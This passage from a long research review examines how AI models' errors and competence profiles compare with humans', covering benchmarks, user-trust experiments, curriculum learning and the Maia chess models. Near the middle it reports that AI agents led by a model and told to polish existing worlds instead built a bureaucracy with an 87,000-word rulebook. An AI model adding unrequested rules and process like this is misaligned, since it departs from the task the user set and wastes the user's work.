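In the newest comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) showed 80 black silhouettes to 45 models, including general-purpose chat models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared their errors with those of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those reached the average κ between two people, 0.489. The median κ for the other 30 was 78% of that average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, although the test included two later versions of Opus. More accurate models can evidently make humanlike errors, but they don't reliably become more humanlike with each release.

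These figures are uncertain because 80 pictures is a small sample and κ is a noisy measure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses that problem. The human standard is also loose, since κ among the ten people ranged from 0.15 for the least similar pair to 0.81 for the most similar. Some pairs of people were therefore less similar to each other than most models were to the group.

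### How skills go together across models

The third measure is how strongly skills correlate. Krakauer and others found that a single general factor explains more of the variation among AI models than among people, though less among recent models than earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarizes results on many benchmarks in one number, its Capabilities Index. Such an index is useful only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

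A high score doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A strong general factor also does not make the models humanlike, and it may partly reflect how much they resemble each other. Li and colleagues found that models' estimates of difficulty agreed more with each other than with students' results, and that the more capable models' estimates had converged. In the spelling study, models' difficulty with the puzzles had an average correlation of 0.46 with that of other models, higher than any model's correlation with human players. This comparison is rough because the correlation between models was for whole puzzles and the correlation with humans was for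 single words. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), models from different families had nearly perfect scores but gave the same wrong answers to some of the hardest questions.

If models do share a profile of their own, what users learn about one model's weaknesses will partly carry over to the next, but a second model will be less useful as a check on the first. Two models that each make errors on 5% of questions will both be wrong on 0.25% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 5% if they fail on the same questions.

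How humanlike a model is can vary from task to task. Athreya and Malladi gave the same 45 models four visual tasks, such as counting the groups of coloured points in a chart or picking the odd one out of three objects. When models were ranked by how humanlike they were, a model's rank on one task was often a poor guide to its rank on another, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.62. A developer who made a model more humanlike on one task would have to check the others separately.

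### Reliability on simple tasks

Failures on easy tasks are hard to measure precisely. Developers tend to retire a test once models score about 95%, because they assume bad questions cause the remaining errors. Vendrow et al. (2025) checked that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using fifteen such tests that ranged from one-step arithmetic to reading comprehension. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. A reliable model should score 100% on the resulting "platinum" benchmarks.

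Bad questions accounted for most of the errors on many of the tests, but almost every model still made real mistakes on every test except the simplest mathematics ones. Nobody would expect some of these mistakes from a person. Asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out 737 and then rounded up to 738, as if there were a remainder. It made the same error on 20% of similar problems whose right answer was a prime number.

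However, more capable models were more reliable. Average error rates ranged from 11.1% for Mistral Small to 0.75% for OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting, which made no mistakes on ten of the fifteen tests. Safe regions of the kind that Zhou and colleagues had looked for were beginning to appear, at least on tests like these. An error rate of 0.75% is still too high for some long jobs, because a job of 100 such questions will contain at least one mistake more than half the time if errors are independent.

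The models in that study date from January 2025. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (July 2026) found a different kind of unreliability when it ran twelve models three times each on automated assessment work in medical education. Most were highly accurate when they finished the task, but several that were flawless on one run failed completely on another. Tested only on the flawless run, they would have ranked among the best. A human examiner who marks one batch of papers perfectly is unlikely to return the next batch unmarked, so checks designed for human examiners may not test for this kind of failure.

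### Where the unevenness is now

In April 2025, Ethan Mollick called the best models of the time a "Jagged AGI" because they were superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to work out where they could be used (quoted in Willison, 2025). The best models have improved greatly since then. In *The Overhang*, published in September 2026, Mollick mentioned that an AI had apparently solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which had caused controversy. He added that models at the time could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance.

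Two months later, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) described how Anthropic's newest model handled a range of difficult projects. Mollick still calls the model jagged, but finds that the remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and are therefore harder to pin down.

One project was to recreate a 1941 literature course in which the poet W. H. Auden assigned 6,000 pages of reading. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works, annotated with Auden's own published remarks. Mollick checked it himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. The first version, however, was a dull fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game with bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without accounting for what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes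 but had not identified any of them itself.

Another failure was not stopping at the right point. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan, 2026), Mollick had Fable lead a team of AI agents that built 328 virtual worlds of uneven quality in two days. He then told it to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. Within days, the agents had created a bureaucracy around the task, including an 87,000-word rulebook.

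Many teachers have designed dull courses, and many organizations have written too many rules. But it would be unusual for a person to combine failures like these with the model's level of scholarship. Someone who could read all of Auden's scholarship and annotate 35 major works from it would probably also see that the course was joyless. Users who judge the model's taste by its scholarship will therefore expect too much, even if it never makes a simple mistake.

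This is one person's experience with projects he chose himself. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to test the model on the same tasks. In September 2026, Bhatia wrote that AI models could still make basic blunders.

For short questions with definite answers, the evidence mostly suggests that the harmful part of the gap is closing. The best models fail less often on easy items, and much of the remaining mismatch with human difficulty comes from their success on hard ones. Low correlations and low values of κ can make that success look like a defect. People who use human difficulty to decide what to ask will miss some of what the models can do, but this part of the mismatch doesn't expose them to errors.

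The gap may have moved to long, open-ended work rather than closed. Every measure of human difficulty described here needs questions that have a right answer and that many people have tried. Nobody has tabulated how often people polish a project for too long or fail to notice that a course is dull. If models' failures have shifted to tasks like these, the standard measures will show the gap closing anyway. Hong's test comes closer to such work, but a model that falls short of Epoch's standard isn't necessarily unlike a person, since many people would fall short of it too.

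Failures of this kind are also harder to learn from. A user who sees an obvious mistake in one answer out of ten soon starts checking. If mistakes come once in a thousand answers, the user suffers less harm but may go months without learning where to be careful. A user who can't tell a good reading of a poem from a merely confident one may never notice the mistake.

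## What people assume about AI and how far experience corrects them

The case for reshaping AI systems is strongest if people keep expecting a human competence profile no matter how long they use AI, and weakest if a few dozen examples correct them. Dreyfuss and Raux, then economists at Harvard, ran the fullest set of experiments on this.

### Guessing where ChatGPT succeeds

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. They measured how hard each question was for adults recruited online, and gave the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everyone got right, so how hard a question was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would fail it.

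The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten of the questions and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered each correctly. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate estimates.

| Questions | Estimate for a person | Estimate for ChatGPT | ChatGPT's actual success |
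|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for people | about 85% | about 90% | about 80% |
| Hardest for people | about 30% | about 65% | about 80% |
| Average | 64% | 80% | 82% |

Participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's overall level was almost exactly right, but they misjudged its profile, expecting too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

Estimates for ChatGPT fell by 0.32 percentage points for each point of human difficulty, about half as steeply as estimates for people. This looks like partial projection, but it could also be because most participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than a typical person. The ability model predicts a flatter line for a stronger agent. Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar slope, 0.35, among the most optimistic tenth of those judging people. So participants may have thought of ChatGPT much like a person who is good at mathematics.

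The study's design may have strengthened the effect, because participants had just tried each question themselves, which people who paste a problem into a chatbot usually haven't done. Difficulty also explained only about 12% of the variation in estimates for ChatGPT, compared with 39% for people. 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%. Some participants may have assumed that a computer doesn't get school mathematics wrong.

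### What one answer changes

The experiment also tested how a single answer changes expectations. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT would correctly answer one of the hardest questions, saw how it had done on a different question, and then revised their estimate. The revisions followed the pattern the ability model predicts.

In this experiment, the difficulty of a question affected expectations of ChatGPT more when it succeeded than when it failed. The paper's regression estimates imply that a success on a hard question raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

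The difference may depend on what participants had to predict. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalize directly between questions of similar difficulty. Participants always predicted performance on a hard question, so a success on another hard question would seem especially relevant and a failure on an easy one less so. An experiment that asked them to predict performance on easy questions might find that such failures have a larger effect. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people judged a model less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggests that such judgements may have little effect on what people will pay to use a tool.

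### Why belief in a single ability leads to all or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux show that more evidence won't always correct a mistaken belief if people interpret the evidence through the ability model. Suppose a manager has equal numbers of easy and hard questions and can give each type to people or to an AI system. People get 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right. The AI gets 66% of each type right.

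| Who does the work | Overall success |
|---|---|
| People do everything | 50.5% |
| AI does everything | 66% |
| People do the easy questions, AI the hard ones | 72% |

Suppose the manager starts with the best arrangement and sees the AI get 66% of the hard questions right. By the ability model's formula, anyone that good at hard questions should get about 96% of the easy ones right, so the manager gives the AI the easy questions too. The AI then gets only 66% of them right, fewer than people would have.

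Given that result, the manager should give the easy questions back to people. But a manager who believes in a single ability looks for one level of ability that fits all the results, and the best fit implies 90% success on easy questions and 42% on hard ones. Both figures are better than people's, so the manager keeps using the AI for everything. Comparing the AI with people on the easy questions alone would reveal the mistake, but a manager who believes in a single ability has no reason to make that comparison.

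Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this result. An equilibrium here is a decision the manager would keep after seeing its results. If the manager fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, using it for only one type of task is never an equilibrium, even when that would be best. Never using it is always an equilibrium, because a manager who never tries the AI sees no evidence that could improve a low opinion of it. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if the AI does well enough overall. In the example, the AI meets this condition because its two success rates add up to more than people's (132 against 101).

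In an extension where the AI improves over time, the same manager adopts it too late and then uses it too widely. The example suggests that the delay can be the worse mistake. Using the AI for everything is 6 percentage points worse than the best arrangement, while not using it at all is 21.5 points worse.

### Sixty decisions with feedback

The theorem assumes that projection never weakens. To see what people do in practice, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 participants 60 questions, half easy and half hard, with the same success rates as in the example. For each question, participants chose a person or an AI and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who should answer ten more questions of each type. About half worked with "Morgan", an assistant presented as humanlike, and the others with an AI presented as a black box.

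| Final decision | Humanlike assistant | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard questions only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Anything else | 11% | 12% |

More than half of people settled on the best choice even with the humanlike assistant, which nobody should have done if they fully projected human difficulty onto the AI. Either the feedback had corrected them or they had never fully projected.

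The black-box presentation also lowered people's opinion of the AI, but this alone doesn't seem to explain the reduction in over-adoption. Lower trust should have led more people to reject the AI, yet the table shows almost no increase in other choices, and the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations. By the end, participants' beliefs about the black box's success on easy questions were uncorrelated with their beliefs about its success on hard ones, so they no longer seemed to assume that a single ability determined both.

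The 34% figure probably makes people look more stubborn than they are, because participants saw only the results of the options they chose. Someone who split the 30 easy questions evenly would have seen the AI succeed on about 10 of 15 and people on about 12 of 15. With such small numbers, the AI would look at least as good as people about 30% of the time by chance. The mistake also led to only about one extra failure in the final 20 questions, so even an open-minded learner might have chosen AI for everything. The gap between 34% and 15% is better evidence of projection, since both groups faced the same success rates.

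In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced over-adoption, but participants didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which questions were harder for people. For the second sample, the researchers labelled the two types of question as grade-school and high-school level. The improvement from 55% to 73% therefore comes from one fairly small sample (p = 0.046).

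### Strange answers and lost users

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether the kind of error affects real decisions. They used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a library of human-checked answers. Its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers the wrong question.

The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two users asked the same question in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. In each pair, one misunderstanding was one a person might make, and the other was much stranger, such as a reply about baby food to a question about car seats. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless.

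In the experiment, 905 current or expectant parents read three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two failures that were stranger for some parents than for others. Parents who saw the stranger failures lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other parents did, and their trust in it fell 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Of those who saw the more reasonable failures, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

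Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about six) had asked the chatbot a question (p = 0.045). Because so few people used it, the choice of link is stronger evidence than later use.

It is less clear that these parents reasoned badly. Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so those who turned away gave up a good service. But they had seen only five answers and had no way to know that a service could fail strangely on some questions and still do well on others. A strange failure also has an advantage over a near miss, because the reader can see at once that the answer is useless. Since the experiment stopped after two failures, it can't show whether longer use would have restored their trust.

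### When projection is a sensible default

Dreyfuss and Raux don't take a position on whether projection is an error. Most users know little about how an AI system works or what its training data contained, but they have a lifetime's knowledge of what people find hard. In the paper's model, a user starts from a task's human difficulty and adjusts it after getting a rough impression of how hard the task is for the AI. The weight on human difficulty is

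λ = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σ_H²)

where σₛ² measures how noisy the impression is, and σ_H² measures how far the user thinks the AI's difficulties might differ from human ones. If the noise is four times as large as the expected difference, λ is 0.8, so the user relies mostly on human difficulty. Averaging four independent impressions of the task cuts the noise to a quarter and lowers λ to 0.5, and averaging sixteen lowers it to 0.2. On this account, experience weakens projection by itself, provided that users can see how well the AI did.

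Users could instead ignore how hard tasks are for humans and learn about each task separately. They would avoid a false assumption, but they would learn slowly and might go without useful help in the meantime. The better approach depends on the system. A task's difficulty for humans did not predict how well ChatGPT 3.5 performed it. Projection would have worked better with the newer models that Li and colleagues tested on exams, since it would mainly have made users too cautious.

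Dreyfuss and Raux propose one remedy for users and another for training, which could take account of how reasonable a mistake seems to people as well as how hard they find the task. Raux suggests in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that training maximize a success rate weighted by what people infer from the answers, because some mistakes damage trust more than others. These weights would reflect a mistake's effect on users' trust, which isn't the same as the harm it does.

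For users, Dreyfuss and Raux suggest simple notices about where AI does well and badly. They tested neither of these remedies, but their experiment did test a third: removing the humanlike presentation, which is easy to do and leaves the competence profile unchanged.

### Expectations that carry over between tasks

Chatbots do many unrelated tasks, so users also have to judge how well performance on one task predicts performance on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten rounds of each of three tasks. A simulated AI was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day trip, and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered on their own or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would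 get the next one right.

Participants carried some of their opinion of the AI from one job to the next. Those who ended a job with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. This could partly reflect a habit of rating everything high or low. But the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier job also predicted the next starting estimate in an analysis that left out participants' earlier opinions. Since the order of the jobs was random, this suggests that participants' experience on one job affected their estimates for the next.

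Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would start afresh with each job, which was true in their simulation because performance on one job did not predict performance on another. That standard is too strict for real systems, since models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. A carry-over of about a third is also too small to suggest that people assume a single ability across such different jobs. The all-or-nothing argument seems more likely to apply within a subject such as mathematics than across everything a chatbot does.

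Participants were slow to change their minds within each job. Biswas and colleagues compared each change with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would recommend:

change in belief = (result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is the weight of the person's initial belief. To estimate n₀, the researchers asked participants beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate. Suppose someone starts at 80%, with that belief given the weight of nine earlier observations, and the first answer is wrong. The recommended change is (0 − 0.8) / (9 + 1), a fall of 8 percentage points. Participants typically changed their estimates by about half the recommended amount. Errors in measuring n₀ could explain part of the shortfall, although the figure stayed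 close to half when the researchers varied their assumptions.

People acted on these beliefs. A 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, and 10 points more self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%, each with the other held constant. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy began with slightly higher expectations of the AI, so knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people more cautious.

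Learning a system's overall accuracy may not change how people respond to its advice. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, then revised their judgement after an AI's recommendation. They did this 160 times. About half of them had learned how the AI was trained and how often it was right.

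In both groups, people changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a confident judgement, and less when they had been unsure. A Bayesian calculation gives the opposite pattern. If an AI is right 75% of the time on both age groups, its advice should raise a 50% belief to 75%, a change of 25 points, while contrary advice should lower a 95% belief only to 86%, a change of 9. The study measured beliefs about the people in the photographs, not about the AI's abilities, so it can't show how well participants understood the system. But it suggests an accuracy figure alone won't stop people from giving up sound judgements too easily.

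### How well people predict people

The case for a humanlike profile assumes that people would be good at predicting a system that had one. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this assumption with a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. After playing 30 rounds, 119 students watched the first 50–75% of each recorded landing attempt and predicted whether it would succeed. An AI had flown half of the attempts and a person the other half.

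The AI and the person each succeeded on 60% of the recordings, but the person tended to steady the craft above the target and then descend, while the AI often touched down outside the flags and slid into place.

| Pilot | Students knew who was flying | Correct predictions, successful landings | Correct predictions, failed landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| Person | Yes | 69.8% | 65.9% |
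| AI | No | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Person | No | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Students predicted the human pilot better than the AI pilot even when they didn't know which was flying, so the difference came from how the pilots flew and not from attitudes to AI. Vafa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their experiment with unlabelled answers. The students thought they had predicted both pilots equally well. Those who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

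Even the predictions about the person were only moderately accurate. Weighted by the share of successes and failures, about 67% of them were correct, compared with about 58% of those about the AI. Someone who ignored the recordings and always predicted success would have been right 60% of the time. Kandul and colleagues gave no feedback on the predictions, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the gap would have closed with practice.

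Participants in the mathematics experiment also predicted other people's performance imperfectly. People's actual success falls by one point for each point of human difficulty, by definition, but participants' estimates for other people fell by only 0.66 points. They underestimated how well people do on easy questions and overestimated how well they do on hard ones. Their estimates were still much more informative about people than about ChatGPT.

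Psychologists have also found that people expect others to be more rational than they are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) discuss this research in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* and use data on thousands of choices between gambles to show that language models make a similar assumption. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble pays $6 on average, so a person who always maximized the average payoff would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

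People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule of taking the option with the higher average payoff, but when GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule. Its predictions were closer to people's real choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose instead. In a separate task, GPT-4o inferred what people wanted from their choices, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. The researchers conclude that the models' outputs match people's expectations of each other more closely than they match how people behave.

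A system that makes the mistakes people actually make may therefore differ from one that makes the mistakes people expect. Training on records of human behaviour is meant to produce the first kind, but users would find the second easier to predict. The evidence from gambles concerns preferences, not success at tasks, so it can't show how much the two kinds would differ. The mathematics experiment suggests that they would rank tasks in the same order of difficulty but differ in how hard they find them. The shared order would be enough for many everyday predictions.

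### Learning outside the experiments

The experiments show that projection is common but that many people can learn to use a system well despite it. The experiments probably make this learning look easier than it is in ordinary use, because participants in the two delegation studies saw at once whether each answer was right, and the questions came in clearly labelled types. A programmer whose code fails to run gets similar feedback, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not find out for a year whether the answer was right, and until then can't correct their expectations, however often they use the system.

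In other ways, the experiments may understate what people can learn. Each delegation study gave participants only one short session, while many people now use chatbots every day. The professional chess and Go players had years of practice and clear results to learn from. None of these studies followed ordinary users for months to see whether their expectations changed. The systems were also either simulated or far behind today's best models.

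Whether it is better to reshape models or teach users may therefore depend on the kind of work. Where results are quick and clear, users can discover much of a system's competence profile for themselves, and a plainer presentation may help them. The case for reshaping the model is stronger where mistakes stay hidden, because users may never correct their first guess about what it can do.

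## What curriculum, imitation and distillation can do to a profile

A developer who wanted a language model to have a humanlike competence profile would have to produce it through training, because nobody writes a model's abilities by hand. Developers control the order in which a model sees its examples, the answers it learns to reproduce, and the material it never sees. Researchers have experimented with all three, though usually for reasons other than making a system's failures predictable.

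### Lessons in a human order

Curriculum learning presents training examples to a model in a planned order, much as schools teach addition before algebra. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) defines a curriculum by a difficulty score for each example, a schedule for how much of the data the model may use at each stage, and an order, such as easy to hard. One schedule in the paper gives the model only the easiest fifth of the examples for the first 80% of training and then adds the rest.

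A model that learns tasks in a humanlike order doesn't necessarily end up with humanlike abilities. Suppose a model learns 100 tasks in order, from the easiest for people to the hardest. If training stops after 90, the ten tasks it fails are the ten that people find hardest, so difficulty concordance is perfect. If it learns all 100, it has the same profile as a model that learned them in any other order. And if it forgets early tasks while learning later ones, it fails on easy tasks even though it learned them first. The order therefore matters to users only if it affects what the model can't do when training ends.

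Neural networks seem to learn examples in an order of their own. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of one image classifier, ResNet-50, and 22 copies of a weaker one, AlexNet, and recorded how early the copies learned each picture. The orders for the two classifiers had a correlation of 0.87. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others, and networks rarely began to misclassify a picture once they had learned it. The pictures a network still got wrong were therefore mostly those that came late in the shared order.

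This order doesn't come from the pictures alone. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned a set of pictures in an order that correlated only 0.35 with a network's. Hacohen and colleagues did not compare the networks with people, so their results can't show whether the pictures networks learn last are also the ones people find hardest. A shared order might help explain why models' difficulties resemble each other's more than they resemble people's.

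Developers can change the order in which a network learns things, but this may not change much else. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers and found that showing the hardest pictures first made networks learn hard pictures sooner. Yet on two standard image datasets, none of 540 combinations of schedule and order clearly beat ordinary training, and on one dataset the best average came from a random order. The researchers measured overall accuracy, so the remaining errors may have differed from one order to another.

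An easy-to-hard order did help when the researchers cut training to a tenth of its length or less, and when they gave some of the pictures wrong labels. With wrong labels, part of the benefit came from leaving out bad data. At two of the four noise levels, the best schedules in effect never used the mislabelled pictures. Large language models usually read vast amounts of messy text only once, which is closer to these conditions than to standard image training, so results on pictures can't settle whether a curriculum helps language models. Theory gives little reason to expect a lasting effect, though. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), a curriculum speeds up learning but has little effect on final performance when each example appears only once.

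### Training language models like children

Children learn to speak from far less language than models need, which has led many researchers to copy how children learn. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, slightly more than a child encounters by age 13. More than half of the text was speech, and about 40% came from sources made or suitable for children.

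Of the 31 teams, 13 tried a curriculum. Some sorted sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, and others gradually enlarged the model's vocabulary. Most of these attempts produced no consistent improvement, and CLIMB, a systematic comparison of many curricula, found few gains. The winning entry modified the network's design and went through the text more than 450 times, far more repetition than a child gets.

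Other childlike methods have done no better. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry that learned through interaction outperformed the entries in the main text-only track, and no entry that combined text with other media beat the organizers' baselines.

Some curricula help small models. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a curriculum raised the winning score for language understanding from 59.70 to 60.99. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.42 percentage points from sorting examples by how strongly they influence the model. The paper suggests that this order helps because it suits the mechanics of training, not because it resembles a child's development.

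Better scores also don't make a model more humanlike. Warstadt and colleagues cite an entry in which Steuer and colleagues found that models with higher benchmark scores were no better at predicting measures of how people process language. In the Chinese challenge, different systems won the tracks for modelling human cognition and for language understanding.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026) ran a more direct test in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*. They trained models of up to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in different orders, one of which sorted text by the age at which people learn the words in it. That order did not consistently improve or worsen scores on grammar tests.

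Other orders did affect particular skills. Putting texts with less varied verbs first improved accuracy on one type of question by about nine points on average, though not in the largest model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. A curriculum can therefore change a small model's profile, but Elgaar and Amiri give no reason to think the profile becomes more human. The formulas are also a poor guide to what suits a child, since the texts that scored low on these measures, which the models read first, tended to contain computer code and structured data.

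### Ordering the data of larger models

Recent work on larger models gives more support to curricula as a way of saving computation. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens. To check that the benefit didn't come merely from leaving out the most difficult texts, they compared models trained on the same selected data in curriculum order and shuffled. The ordered data gave better results.

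*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025) suggests why earlier gains were small. Some curricula save the best text for last, but training usually makes smaller adjustments to the model as it goes on, so the best text has the least effect. After changing the training method to avoid this, the researchers improved average benchmark scores by 1.64% over shuffling in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They sorted the text by quality, not by how hard people find it.

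These studies report averages, which can hide a change of profile. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) break their results down by difficulty in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They trained existing models further on word problems that need one to five reasoning steps, then tested them on problems of up to 18 steps. The table shows the share of problems solved by one small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

| Steps needed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 or more |
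|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the practice | 95% | 62% | 39% | 27% | 17% | 3% |
| Practice in random order | 98% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 59% | 27% |
| Practice from easy to hard | 98% | 99% | 91% | 77% | 61% | 28% |

Practice helped greatly, but its order made almost no difference at any level. Success fell as problems got longer whichever order the researchers used, so this pattern doesn't depend on an easy-to-hard curriculum. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any order across six models and two training methods. The training method mattered more. Rewarding a model for correct answers generally improved its performance on problems harder than those in training, while training it to copy worked solutions sometimes reduced that performance.

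The largest of these models had nine billion parameters. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025), however, reports that some curricula change a model's final mathematical ability, not only how fast it learns. Training order may therefore matter more than the table suggests, but that wouldn't show that it makes a model's failures more like people's.

Language models may also learn skills in a similar order, as image classifiers do. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models on 91 simple tasks during training and recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task. Across 45 pairs of models, the average correlation between the orders was 0.81. It was 0.87 for two models from the same developer, one trained mostly on code and the other on ordinary language. The models learned to copy text first and to do multi-step arithmetic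 late.

That sounds much like school, but there were exceptions. Some tasks combined two simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. In 22 of 76 cases, models mastered the combination before at least one of its parts, and in three cases before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word. Users who judge a model as they would a colleague would not expect this.

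### The same lessons, different abilities

The same lessons can leave people and models with different abilities. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, invented a ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. They taught it to 72 people and three language models through true-or-false statements about neighbouring pairs, always naming the two people in the same order. A learner might see "Lincoln is better than Einstein" many times but never a statement about the two that named Einstein first.

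All the models learned the statements perfectly, and most of the participants learned them with few mistakes. The 54 participants who passed the learning stage averaged between 86% and 90% on a test that included reversed statements and comparisons between people further apart in the ranking. The models fell to chance on the reversed statements, though nothing in their answers to the original questions gave reason to expect this.

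Han and McClelland attribute the difference to what people did with the lessons. Many participants combined the pairs into a single ranked list without being told to, and these participants did best. When the researchers put a ranked list in the prompt, one of the models performed almost perfectly. That model could use the list but hadn't formed one during training, so changing the order of the lessons might not have closed the gap.

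### Copying human chess moves

Imitation trains a model to predict what a person would do, whether or not that is the best thing to do. Chess is a good place to try this because websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games, including the mistakes, by players of known skill.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) describe Maia, a set of nine chess models. Each learned from 12 million online games between players in a narrow rating band. The bands ranged from about 1100 to 1900, on a website where the average rating was 1525. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but it learns from human games instead of games against itself, and it doesn't search through possible continuations. When the researchers added search, Maia matched people's moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often.

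"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" compared Maia with Stockfish, the leading traditional chess engine, and Leela, an open version of AlphaZero. The table shows which players each version predicted best and how many of their moves it matched.

| Program | Players it predicted best | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 1 move deep | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 1900 | 41.1% |
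| Leela, weak version | 1100 | 31.4% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

In search depth, one "move" is a turn by one player. No program could match every move that players make, because players of equal skill often choose different moves in the same position.

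Weakening a system to a human level doesn't give it human weaknesses, as the Stockfish results illustrate. Chess sites make their engines easier to beat by limiting how far ahead they search, but even the shallowest version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves.

Maia comes much closer to a humanlike profile. Each model best predicts players near the level it was trained on, and Maia also matched large mistakes better than Leela did. But it probably doesn't make every kind of human mistake, because it picks the single most likely move. If four of ten similar players find the best move in a position and the other six each make a different mistake, the most likely move is the best one, even though most of the players missed it. An imitator of this kind therefore reproduces the errors people share but not those that vary from person to person, which may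 make it easier to predict.

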